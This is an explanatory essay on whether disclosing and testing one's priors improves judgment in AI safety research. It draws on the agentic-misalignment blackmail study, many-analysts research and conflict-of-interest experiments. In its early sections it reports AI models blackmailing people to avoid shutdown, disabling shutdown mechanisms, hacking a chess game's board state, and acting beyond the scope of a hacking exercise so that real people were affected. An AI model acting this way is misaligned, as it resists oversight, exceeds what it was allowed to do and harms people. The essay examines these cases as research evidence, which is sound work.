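# Structured reflexivity in AI safety research: does disclosing and testing one's own priors improve judgment?

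## What it means to disclose and test one's own views

Structured reflexivity means following a set procedure to state and test the assumptions, values and interests behind one's own judgment. In sociology and anthropology, reflexivity is a researcher's examination of how their own position shapes the findings. The structured kind adds steps that an outsider can check, such as a written disclosure or a dated prediction. It has an obvious use in AI safety, the study of how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it, because people in that field regularly draw opposite conclusions from the same result.

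For example, in 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that models from several AI companies would blackmail a user in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown. In one scenario, a model working as a company's assistant learned from emails that an employee who might block its goal was having an affair, and threatened to use this against the employee. A worried researcher who reads the transcript sees a dangerous disposition that could surface again in real use, while an equally competent but sceptical colleague sees a model that followed the cues of a story.

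Both readings have published defenders. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, hold that the blackmail study provides relatively little evidence about propensity, meaning the tendency to act this way without a push, because the scenario closed off other routes to the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, treat the failures they found in newer scenarios of the same kind as "early warning signs", though they concede that they deliberately looked for failures. They add that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. That progress doesn't settle the two researchers' disagreement, since better behaviour on a well-known test could mean either that training removed a disposition or that the model merely learned the test.

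### Why the dispute does not settle itself

A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but according to *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper on how to tell malign intent from confusion, researchers have no access to the ground truth about why a model acted. The paper therefore treats agreement among independent experiments as the best available standard. Larger predictions about AI are also hard to check. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a 2025 essay by writers who expect AI to change society gradually, says the field lacks ways of resolving its forecasts and suggests that people might not know whether anyone had built artificial general intelligence even after the fact.

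The events that matter most, such as an AI takeover, also have no precedent, so researchers cannot estimate a base rate from past cases as an insurer can for house fires. Experience with human wrongdoers may carry over badly to language models.

Researchers' concepts can also depend on their assumptions. Suppose they define misalignment as harm that a system causes while knowing that this violates the user's intent, and a mistake as harm that it causes without knowing this. The distinction is hard to apply because someone has to decide what a language model "knew". Summerfield and colleagues give a smaller example from a study of models playing chess against a strong engine. One model, OpenAI's o3, tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74% of games, which they accept as hacking. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, on the ground that the model might be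 trying to confuse the engine, though an unexpected move may simply be a bad one.

Sceptics can point to past false alarms. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, an essay on investigating such incidents, collects ten cases of worrying behaviour with benign explanations. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, but stopped doing so once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. The cases were hand-picked to illustrate false alarms, so they show that benign explanations are common enough to check for, but not how often such explanations are correct.

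### Priors, worldviews and myside bias

With so little feedback, a researcher's judgment depends heavily on their prior, the probability they give a claim before seeing the evidence under discussion. The sceptic's low prior may rest on those false alarms and on years of sensational reporting about AI. The worried researcher also has reasons, some of which Summerfield and colleagues themselves grant. Training can reward the wrong goal, and models learn from text full of human schemes.

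A prior concerns one claim, while a worldview is a bundle of assumptions, vocabulary, trusted methods and values that shapes how a person reads evidence in general. The normal-technology guide also includes predictions and interpretations of evidence, leaves open whether values belong, and stresses that the parts reinforce one another. That is why an argument against one part often fails to change the others, and why the guide and its best-known opponents, who expect superintelligence soon, disagree even about which questions divide them.

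People can interpret the same evidence differently just because one of them knows a concept that the other doesn't. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that capable AI systems will mostly seek the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, whatever their final goals. If a model blackmails someone to avoid shutdown, a person who knows the idea will probably see a prediction come true, while a person who doesn't will probably see a curiosity. Differences in values seem to matter less than one might expect. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzed optimists and pessimists on the Lex Fridman podcast and found that they disagreed mainly about causes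 and forecasts. Podcast guests are an odd sample, but if the finding holds more widely, a researcher who disclosed only moral commitments would leave out most of what drives the disagreement.

Myside bias is the tendency to look for, weigh and produce evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. A strong prior is not a fault in itself, but it becomes a problem when one also uses it to decide how much weight to give new evidence.

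Summerfield and colleagues draw their warning from attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Francine Patterson, who raised the gorilla Koko, called herself Koko's "mother", and collaborators regularly accused her of reading too much into the signs. Her attachment was well known, but nobody could use that knowledge to tell which of Koko's signs were real. Herb Terrace, a Columbia psychologist, also began as an enthusiast, but he documented every interaction between his chimpanzee Nim and the trainers, so he could check Nim's signs against the videos. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see, and he changed his mind. Summerfield and colleagues see a similar risk in research on scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by an AI system, where a small and close-knit group with a sincere fear of powerful AI writes most of the papers.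 Sceptics also have reputations at stake, so the warning applies to them too.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how a prior and a piece of evidence combine. Its second ingredient is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. With probabilities written as odds, the rule is one multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

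Suppose the two researchers are judging whether a certain model would, in ordinary use, harm people to protect its goals. They agree that 40% of models with this disposition would blackmail someone in the test, as would 10% of models without it, so blackmail has a likelihood ratio of 4. The sceptic starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or 31%. The worried researcher starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and ends at 4 to 1, or 80%. Their estimates are still 49 points apart, although they interpreted the same evidence in the same way.

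Disclosure helps here because a reader who hears only "80%" cannot tell how much of that figure comes from the test. If the worried researcher adds "and I started at 50%", the reader can divide the final odds by the starting odds to recover the ratio of 4, then apply it to their own prior. A reader who starts at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, arrives at odds of 4 to 3, or 57%.

The two might also disagree about the test itself. The sceptic thinks the scenario puts so much pressure on models that 40% of harmless ones would blackmail someone, compared with 60% of dangerous ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The worried researcher thinks only 4% of harmless models would, compared with 40% of dangerous ones, which gives a ratio of 10.

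| | Prior | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 4 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 10% | 14% | 31% | 53% |
| Worried researcher | 50% | 60% | 80% | 91% |
| Reader | 25% | 33% | 57% | 77% |

The sceptic now puts the probability at 14% and the worried researcher at 91%. A reader who knows only their priors, and assumes the old ratio of 4, will wrongly estimate these figures as 31% and 80%. If they publish their conclusions beside their priors, the reader can again work out the ratios, but will not know which to adopt. The sceptic's ratio would take the reader's own answer to 33%, and the worried researcher's would take it to 77%. To choose between them, the reader needs the reasons behind each ratio.

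Myside bias can enter the same calculation through the choice of ratio. If the sceptic chose 1.5 because harmless models also give way under such pressure, the ratio reflects a limit of the test. But if the sceptic lowered the ratio because the result sounded far-fetched, they have counted the same doubt twice, once in the low prior and again in the low ratio. The worried researcher can make the opposite error by choosing 10 because the result fits their fears.

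Experiments can narrow a dispute about the ratio but rarely settle it. The warning-shot essay reports a result by Hopman and colleagues, who removed from the blackmail prompt an instruction telling the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The blackmail rate for Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%. A sceptic will say that one sentence produced most of the behaviour, while a worried researcher will ask why the model still resorted to blackmail 18% of the time.

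A more recent incident raises the same issue. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of a hacking exercise in nine of 43 runs at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and affected real people and organisations. The model often wrote in its reasoning that its targets were simulated, and a sceptic might lower the ratio because this sounds like an innocent explanation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the exercise in simulation and found that the justifications for this belief were invalid. In these simulations, the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour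 as important evidence of alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. These findings are a good reason for a higher ratio, though they come from replicas of the incident, so some of the sceptic's usual doubt about simulated settings applies to them.

A worldview can also push a likelihood ratio close to 1, so that the evidence barely changes one's beliefs. When the release of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 disappointed many people, interest in the normal-technology position surged. Its proponents found this strange because they expect AI to affect society slowly even if capabilities advance rapidly. One weak release was therefore hardly evidence for their view.

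### Four practices

Disclosure means telling readers about the priors, commitments or interests behind a judgment. As the example shows, this helps readers adjust for a researcher's starting point, but the prior alone helps much less when the ratio is in dispute. Red-teaming one's own view means searching for the strongest reasons that one's conclusion is wrong. In the blackmail case, the worried researcher would list every way a harmless model could produce that transcript, which may raise the 4%. The sceptic would ask what a dangerous model would have done differently.

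Preregistration means recording hypotheses, predictions or analysis plans, with a date, before the results are known. If both researchers had written down their percentages before the test ran, neither could have changed them to fit the outcome. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test or inquiry together and report it together, so the sceptic and the worried researcher would have to agree on a scenario whose result both accept as informative. Some of these collaborations look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's mind about a larger disputed claim. Forecasting researchers have developed ways to measure how much a given crux matters.

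### What "better judgment" can mean

Whether disclosing and testing one's views improves judgment depends on what counts as improvement. The most obvious measure is accuracy, which for probability forecasts is usually measured with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 70%, for example, can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%. Some studies add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.

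Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of the predicted events. If a person is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they rate at 70% happen. Calibration differs from accuracy. If five of ten events happen, a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A forecaster who says 90% for the five that happen and 10% for the five that don't is less well calibrated, because the forecasts are too cautious, but scores 0.01 and is far more useful.

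A judgment can also be better because others can interpret and correct it. When the sceptic publishes the 10%, the 1.5 and the reasons for both, readers can find the step they reject, replace it and recalculate, although the sceptic's conclusion is no more accurate than before. In AI safety, this kind of improvement is the easiest to obtain because it does not require waiting for an outcome. Improvements in accuracy and calibration do, and for claims about a model's hidden disposition the outcome may never be known. People can therefore easily mistake a more readable judgment for a more accurate one.

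Agreement is different from all of these. Two researchers can both say 50% although one started at 10% and took the test as strong evidence, with a ratio of 9, while the other started at 50% and thought the test uninformative. They can also agree on 80% and both be wrong, each with a Brier score of 0.64. Splitting the difference does modestly improve the average score. If the pair at 31% and 80% both move to the midpoint, their average Brier score falls from 0.26 to 0.20 if the claim is true, and from 0.37 to 0.31 if it is false. But whoever was nearer the truth gets a worse score, and neither has learned anything about the model. An exchange can also be informative without producing agreement. *Why They Disagree* describes an earlier adversarial collaboration on AI risk in which months of structured exchange between experts produced little convergence but a usable map of what they disagreed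 about.

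## Statements of the researcher's standpoint, and a study that recorded researchers' views first

The simplest way for researchers to disclose their standpoint is to write a positionality statement, a passage describing their background, identity or commitments and how these may bear on the work. The practice comes from qualitative research, which relies on interviews, observation and the interpretation of texts. An interviewer's age, class or politics can change what interviewees say, so teachers of qualitative methods have long encouraged students to examine their own part in a study. *Reflexivity in quantitative research* (Jamieson, Govaart and Pownall, 2023) distinguishes positionality, what researchers know and believe, from reflexivity, what they do with that knowledge.

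Positionality statements are typically short. The University of Michigan's *Positionality Statements in Brief* reproduces one by S. M. Davis, from a 2018 article about the hashtags #BlackGirlsRock and #WhiteGirlsRock. Davis describes herself as an educated Black American woman, which tells readers that she shares an identity with the people she studies. She adds that she has watched discussions in Black online spaces but seldom joins them.

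Psychologists, including quantitative researchers, have since taken up the idea. Pownall and Cordoba, who favour statements in all kinds of research, report that some journals now encourage or require them. They also warn that many statements only list social identities, without explaining how these affected the research. *My Positionality Statement*, a critic's essay, argues that a person's position includes everything they have experienced and done, so someone has to decide which parts to report. The critic expects progressive politics to guide that choice. A list of identities also contains no prior, so a reader cannot use it for the kind of calculation that the blackmail example allowed.

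### Whether authors can see their own bias

Savolainen, Casey and colleagues (2023) argue in *Positionality and Its Problems* that scholars should avoid statements of standpoint altogether, partly because nobody can write a credible one. They reason that a statement is credible only if the author correctly perceives how their position affects the work, and that the author has to perceive this from within that same position. If a sociologist's politics distort her reading of data, they may also distort her account of her politics.

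In *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002), students and airport travellers rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or their fellow travellers. In a follow-up, people who had rated themselves better than average read about how that tendency inflates self-ratings, and still insisted that their own ratings were accurate. *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) found that people of higher cognitive ability had, if anything, a larger blind spot.

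The experiments closest to a positionality statement are in *People Claim Objectivity After Knowingly Using Biased Strategies* (Hansen, Gerbasi and colleagues, 2014). Some participants rated paintings by a method they recognised as biased. Their ratings were biased, but they claimed to have been fairly objective, and they believed in their own objectivity even more strongly after using the method than before. An author who admits a bias in the introduction may therefore feel no less sure of the conclusion.

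Pronin and Kugler (2007), in *Valuing Thoughts, Ignoring Behavior*, traced the blind spot to introspection: people judge others by what they do, but judge themselves by looking inward for a biased motive and finding none. Participants who first learned how much of human judgment is unconscious stopped claiming to be less biased than others. That does not necessarily mean they became less biased, since West and colleagues found that people without the blind spot were no better at avoiding classic reasoning errors.

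Defenders of positionality statements concede that self-assessment is fallible. Karhulahti (2024), in *Positionality statements in science*, compares it with a study's other assumptions, which can also be wrong. Nobody can guarantee that a paper's account of its data exclusions is true either. Karhulahti argues that researchers who describe their own role openly expose it to the same scrutiny as the rest of their materials.

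Part of this reply is consistent with the experiments. They show that people misjudge how far a view has distorted their work, but not that people are wrong about which views they hold. An author can report "I think immigration laws should be looser" fairly reliably, but the experiments discredit claims like "My politics did not affect the analysis." In AI safety, a researcher can fairly reliably report "I put the risk at 50% before the test", but not "my worries did not colour my reading of the transcript."

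### Whether science needs the statements

Even accurate standpoint statements may be unnecessary. Savolainen and colleagues reason that the integrity of a literature depends on scholars criticising one another and competing to be right. That criticism concerns arguments and data, whoever supplied them, so in their view an author's life story adds nothing. They would rather insist on transparent and rigorous methods.

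Jamieson and colleagues reply that transparency about methods starts too late, because by the time researchers publish their data and analysis plan, they have already chosen the question, the population and the earlier work they consider credible. Researchers should therefore ask why they study this question and not another, and whether they are the right people to answer it. Rules for open data can create a false sense of objectivity. Jamieson and colleagues also expect reflexivity to reduce bad practices, such as reporting only the favourable outcomes, but this prediction needs testing.

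Mutual criticism also works best among people who start with different assumptions. If nearly everyone in a field shares an assumption, few will challenge it. Summerfield and colleagues worry about this in research on scheming. Individual statements could reveal such a shared assumption, but an anonymous survey like Field's could do the same without attaching a name to each opinion.

### What disclosure does to impartiality

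The remaining objection is that statements do harm. Science protects impartiality by judging work apart from its author, but statements tell readers who the author is, and readers may then judge the person. In UnHerd's *'Positionality statements' smuggle identity politics into academia* (2023), Savolainen gives two examples from his own career. As a student he published an essay because the editor had mistaken him for an established writer of the same name. About ten years later, his critique of a former president of the American Sociological Association went through double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names, and he believes that only the strength of his arguments counted. He suspects that the real purpose of positionality statements is to signal loyalty to an ideology and to certain identity groups.

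Some evidence suggests that reviewers respond to politics. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, describe a 1975 experiment in which psychologists reviewed one of two manuscripts about student activists. The manuscripts were identical except that one reported higher well-being among activists than among other students, and the other reported lower. Left-leaning reviewers gave better marks to the version favouring the activists. In a more recent experiment, Norwegian researchers rated the design of a fictitious study more highly when its conclusion suited left-liberal views. Reviewers who reward a conclusion for its politics might also reward an author for declared political views.

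Pownall and Cordoba answer that a good statement puts a claim in context and does not rank researchers by identity. The Michigan guidance lets authors who value their privacy write only that they have "lived experience" of a subject. These replies describe how people should write and read the statements, but the objection is about how people will actually read them. Some scholars of power and colonialism also criticize the practice. Gani and Khan (2024) argue in *Positionality statements as a function of coloniality* that public confessions of privilege can reinforce the hierarchies they are meant to expose.

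No experiment appears to have tested how readers or reviewers respond to positionality statements, and the experiments on financial disclosure deal with a different kind of interest. The nearest study is *When research is me-search* (2021), in which laypeople read research proposals on LGBTQ issues or veganism from supposed researchers who disclosed that the topic did or did not affect them personally. Participants who already sympathised with the topic trusted the personally affected researchers more, and unsympathetic participants trusted them less. If journal readers react the same way, a statement will mostly strengthen the opinions they already hold. Editors could reduce this effect in peer review by withholding statements until reviewers have filed their reports.

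### Seventy-three teams and one hypothesis

The debate also depends on whether a researcher's standpoint changes the results of quantitative research. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) provides unusually good evidence on this. The study recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams, mostly sociologists and political scientists. Every team received the same survey data from 31 countries, with figures on immigration, to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The teams first reproduced results from an earlier study that had mostly failed to support the hypothesis. Then they designed their own tests and submitted a plan before running them. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever the result, so nobody needed a striking result to get a publication from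 the study.

The 71 teams produced numerical estimates from 1,253 statistical models. A little over half the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 17% were significantly positive. The teams reached 89 conclusions, because some drew separate ones for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54 conclusions, supported it in 23 and judged in 12 that the data could not test it. Teams could revise their work after seeing everyone else's results, but none did.

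To try to explain the spread, Breznau and colleagues coded 107 features of the analyses and the teams, such as which countries a model covered and how expert the team was. The identified design choices explained 2.6% of the variance in the estimates, and the researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2%, while 95.2% remained unexplained.

That last figure is less alarming than it sounds. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, pointed out that the teams had in effect tested several hypotheses, because they could combine six policy areas with different measures of immigration. Most of the estimates lay in a narrow range around zero, and much of the variation was between models run by the same team. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, put the share of variance between teams at 11.2%, and stressed that this was enough for teams to reach opposite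 conclusions.

### The link between attitude and estimate

Before the analysis began, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws in their country should be tougher (0 on the scale) or more relaxed (6). Breznau and colleagues found no significant link between the answers and the results. Breznau later reanalysed the data with George Borjas, a Harvard economist, and they reported one.

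Their sample was the 158 researchers in the 71 teams with numerical results. Nearly half chose 5 or 6, and only 7.7% chose 1 or 2. Borjas and Breznau classed a team as pro-immigration if more than half its members chose 5 or 6, and as anti-immigration if at least one member chose 1 or 2. They expressed each estimate as the change in the probability that a person supports social programmes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. An estimate of 0.01 means that this probability rises by one percentage point.

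| | Teams | Average estimate | Difference from moderate teams after adjustment | Average peer rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-immigration | 31 | 0.014 | +0.027 | −0.33 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | – | 0.35 |
| Anti-immigration | 9 | −0.019 | −0.057 | 0.03 |

The two camps' unadjusted averages differ in the expected direction, but by only 0.033. The gap grows to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031, once Borjas and Breznau adjust for team size, experience and academic disciplines. They equate the adjusted gap to a move from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the adjusted estimates. Almost all of the increase comes from adjusting for disciplines, which they justify by arguing that a discipline can shape both a researcher's politics and their preferred methods.

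Five choices, in combination, carried much of the gap:

- whether to merge the survey questions on different policies into one measure
- whether to count the immigrants living in a country or the net number arriving
- whether to use a multilevel model to account for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

The models used 58 combinations of these choices, and Borjas and Breznau gave each combination the average estimate of the models that used it. The camps differed by 0.058 on this measure, which is 68% of the full gap. With another measure of a team's politics, the share was 54%. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. These percentages may be too high, because if only one team used a combination, the combination's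 average is that team's own result and reflects everything else the team did differently.

Borjas and Breznau also explain why the 2022 regression showed no link. It held teams' model choices constant, although attitudes may affect results through those choices. Comparing smokers and non-smokers with equally damaged lungs would similarly hide much of the harm of smoking. Their point about the regression is sound, but the 2022 paper also included simple correlations between attitudes and results, with no choices held constant, and these showed no significant link either.

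The ratings in the last column come from other participants, who judged a verbal description of each model without seeing its results. Moderate teams received the highest ratings and pro-immigration teams the lowest. Borjas and Breznau suggest that ideology lowered the quality of the research, but add that the raters may have preferred conventional models, which are not necessarily closer to the truth.

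### The reanalysis

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers but rejected the conclusion. They found that the coding of disciplines effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradicted the ideology hypothesis. This can happen when a category contains only one team, because the model's adjustment for that category completely absorbs the team's average, leaving the team no influence on the estimated link. When they restored the four teams, the link was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they measured and weighted the estimates as in the 2022 paper.

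According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a newsletter article on the dispute, Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 models and found the link significant in three, the original and two close variants. They also criticise the original paper for not explaining why differences between disciplines should hide a link that barely appears in the plain averages. Borjas and Breznau had run their own check, in which the link was significant at the 10% level in 88% of 883 models. The two checks differ so much because each pair decided which models counted as reasonable.

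Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, call the claim of a coding error false and see no need for a correction. In a preprint of this reply, Breznau and Borjas add that Auspurg and Brüderl have re-examined more than ten studies and found fault with every one, which suggests to them that these critics may be biased. A reader could equally suppose that the critics choose weak studies to re-examine. The remark does not bear on whether four teams dropped out of the calculation, and it shows how easily a fact about researchers can distract from a question about their work.

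The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The new rule in economics*, focuses on how noisy the data are. He notes that the original paper marked results as significant at the 10% level, where he expects 5%, and that the reply went up to 20%. Some readers answered that 10% is common in economics. The headline gap of 0.085 passes the 5% threshold, but only with the contested coding of disciplines.

The survey question may also not have captured the relevant belief. A reader's comment under the newsletter article points out that some libertarians favour immigration because they expect it to weaken support for the welfare state, so they would welcome a negative estimate. A view on immigration law is also a policy preference rather than a prior. The organisers did ask about belief in the hypothesis, and Borjas and Breznau report that adjusting for it left their results unchanged.

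The study makes it plausible that researchers' priors and preferences shape findings through many small, defensible choices, but it is weak evidence that this happened among the teams it examined. Borjas and Breznau call their analysis exploratory and stress that it included few anti-immigration teams.

Even if their estimate is right, a statement of each team's attitude would have told readers little. The attitudes and all the adjustments together account for only about 7% of the variation in the estimates. A reader who knew that a team favoured immigration could expect a slightly higher figure on average, but couldn't tell whether that team's figure was too high. Readers would learn more from the team's code and list of model choices, because they could change a choice and rerun the analysis. This supports Savolainen and colleagues' preference for transparent methods.

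The study also cannot show whether stating an attitude changes the researcher's own work. Every participant answered the question before the analysis, so there was no comparison group. A survey answer seen only by the organisers also takes less reflection than a written statement. A proper test would randomly assign some teams to write a statement before all the teams analyse the same data. The statements would also have to be honest. Borjas and Breznau suspect that some participants hid anti-immigration views even in the survey, and a signed statement in a journal would give such researchers more reason to hide them.

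## Disclosing an interest: the coin-jar experiments

Experiments on financial disclosure have a comparison group, which the immigration study lacked. Some people disclose that they stand to gain from a certain answer, while others have the same interest and don't disclose it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that advisers gave more biased advice when the estimators they advised knew about the interest, and that those estimators made less accurate estimates.

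### Six jars of coins

Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, which has the same title as the paper, describes the experiment in full. The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some, the estimators, guessed the value of the coins in six jars after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. They could earn up to $5 for a close guess, and earned nothing if they were more than $5 off. Before guessing, each estimator received a written suggestion from an anonymous adviser, who had examined the jar closely and knew that every jar held between $10 and $30.

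In one group, advisers earned money on the same scale as estimators, so both gained from an accurate guess. In two other groups, advisers earned more the further the guess rose above the true value, up to $5.50. Estimators in one were not told about this conflict of interest. In the other, a note in large bold type under the suggestion told estimators that the adviser's pay depended on how high their guess was. Advisers also recorded a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate, so Cain and colleagues could compare what advisers believed with what they wrote.

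| Average per jar | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

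Advisers with a hidden conflict inflated their suggestions by $3.32 over their private estimates, and advisers with a disclosed conflict inflated theirs by $7.10. Estimators who read the disclosure note trusted the advice less. The typical gap between the suggestion and their guess grew by about $2.50, but the suggestions had risen by $4, so their errors grew by about 30%. Their earnings also fell, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

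The jars held $18.16 on average, so the average guess in the disclosure group was almost right, but only by accident. Students tended to undervalue the jars, and inflated advice pulled the average back towards the truth while individual guesses missed by more. This also explains why a hidden conflict did estimators no harm. To avoid this distortion, Cain and colleagues also measured errors against what the advisers without a conflict thought the jars were worth. By that measure, the average error was $3.41 with a shared interest, $4.52 with a hidden conflict and $6.20 with a disclosed one.

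### Why advisers exaggerated and estimators corrected too little

Cain and colleagues proposed two ways that disclosure could affect advisers. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect the audience to discount it (strategic exaggeration), and they may feel less guilty about giving biased advice because the audience has been warned (moral licensing).

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested each mechanism separately in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, and Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) summarise the results in *The Limits of Transparency*. Support for strategic exaggeration was mixed. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group made it less biased because they expected estimators to dismiss an obvious exaggeration. The evidence for moral licensing was stronger. Participants judged misleading advice less unethical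 if a disclosure came first. This shows that people accept disclosure as an excuse, but not that the excuse motivated the advisers in the coin-jar experiment.

Research on moral licensing usually concerns a broader idea, that people feel free to behave worse after a good deed. Rotella, Jung and Chinn pooled 111 experiments on it in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025) and found a small overall effect of 0.18 standard deviations. The effect was 0.61 when somebody observed the good deed and 0.14 when nobody did. A published disclosure has observers, so the larger figure may be the relevant one, if admitting an interest counts as a good deed.

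It was hard for estimators to correct for the bias in the advice because they could learn its direction from the note but not its size. Cain argues that people also underestimate unconscious bias because they think of a conflict of interest as deliberate corruption. Another difficulty is that people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it, which psychologists call anchoring. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, after showing them a figure 50% too high or too low. Warning some students that the figure came from a person trying to push their answer up or down made no significant difference.

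A second experiment, with 261 participants, replaced the jars with four houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Estimators received a description of each house and kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers with a disclosed conflict wrote out the disclosure by hand. Advisers who shared the estimators' interest suggested about $204,000. Those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000. Estimators now discounted the advice significantly more after disclosure, but still not enough, and their earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.87 per house.

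In 2019, Sunita Sah, a co-author on some of the later work, repeated Cain and colleagues' house-price study. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed their interest, but Sah found little or no evidence that estimators became less accurate. The effect on advisers is therefore better established than the harm to the people they advise.

### Advisers who could refuse the money

None of the advisers in these experiments could avoid the conflict of interest, but in *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let some advisers do so. Advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and learned how many were filled in, while the people they advised saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for an estimate within ten of the correct number. In the first experiment, every adviser earned more if the estimate was too high. In the second and third, advisers could choose between that scheme, which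 paid up to $10, and a safer one that paid $5 if the estimate was accurate.

| Experiment | Disclosure | Advisers with a conflict | Average overstatement in advice (dots) | Accurate estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no choice (97 pairs) | None | 100% | 29 | 28% |
| | Required | 100% | 92 | 13% |
| 2: choice (101 pairs) | None | 63% | 62 | 14% |
| | Required | 33% | 8 | 35% |
| 3: choice (248 pairs) | None | 39% | 57 | 30% |
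| | Required | 16% | 23 | 51% |
| | Optional | 24% | 32 | 52% |

Disclosure helped when advisers could avoid the conflict of interest, mainly because they turned it down, but it backfired when they could not avoid it. In the second experiment, most of the advisers who turned the conflict down gave ethical reasons. When disclosure was optional, every adviser who had refused the conflict and 11 of the 20 who had accepted it chose to disclose their decision. Advisers knew that the other person would learn if they chose not to disclose, which is often not the case in real life.

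In the second experiment, advisers who chose to have a conflict of interest did not give significantly worse advice when they had to disclose it. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people cannot easily excuse themselves for a situation they chose. This explanation is plausible, but only 48 advisers chose the conflict, and the 17 who did so knowing they would have to disclose it may differ from the rest.

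Competition may also restrain advisers. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar market in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

### Reviewers who read the disclosures

Peer reviewers, unlike the novice estimators in the laboratory, are experts who evaluate evidence regularly. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* with 1,480 manuscripts and 838 reviewers, who did not know the authors' names. For each manuscript, software sent the authors' conflict-of-interest declarations to some reviewers and not to others, so both groups judged the same work.

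The analysis used the 888 manuscripts reviewed by both groups. Reviewers who saw the declarations gave an average overall score of 2.74 out of 5, and the others gave 2.70. For the 319 manuscripts with a declared conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85, respectively. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.05 to 0.26, so seeing the declarations is unlikely to have lowered scores by much. Editors had previously said that only a difference of about 0.4 would change their decisions.

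In a follow-up survey, reviewers said that conflicts of interest were important and that they could correct for the ones they knew about. Most remembered reading the declarations, but 81% of those asked said the information had not affected their written review at all.

The trial could not establish whether the conflicted papers were biased, so the reviewers may have been right not to adjust their scores. Only 115 of the 525 manuscripts with declared conflicts reported commercial funding. Reviewers had no instructions on how to use a declaration. Løberg, quoted in the Norwegian medical journal Tidsskriftet (2020), suggests that a conflict might affect how credible a paper seems but not its quality score. John and colleagues note that editors may still use the information, and that authors who expect to disclose may avoid conflicts or soften their claims.

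### OpenAI and FrontierMath

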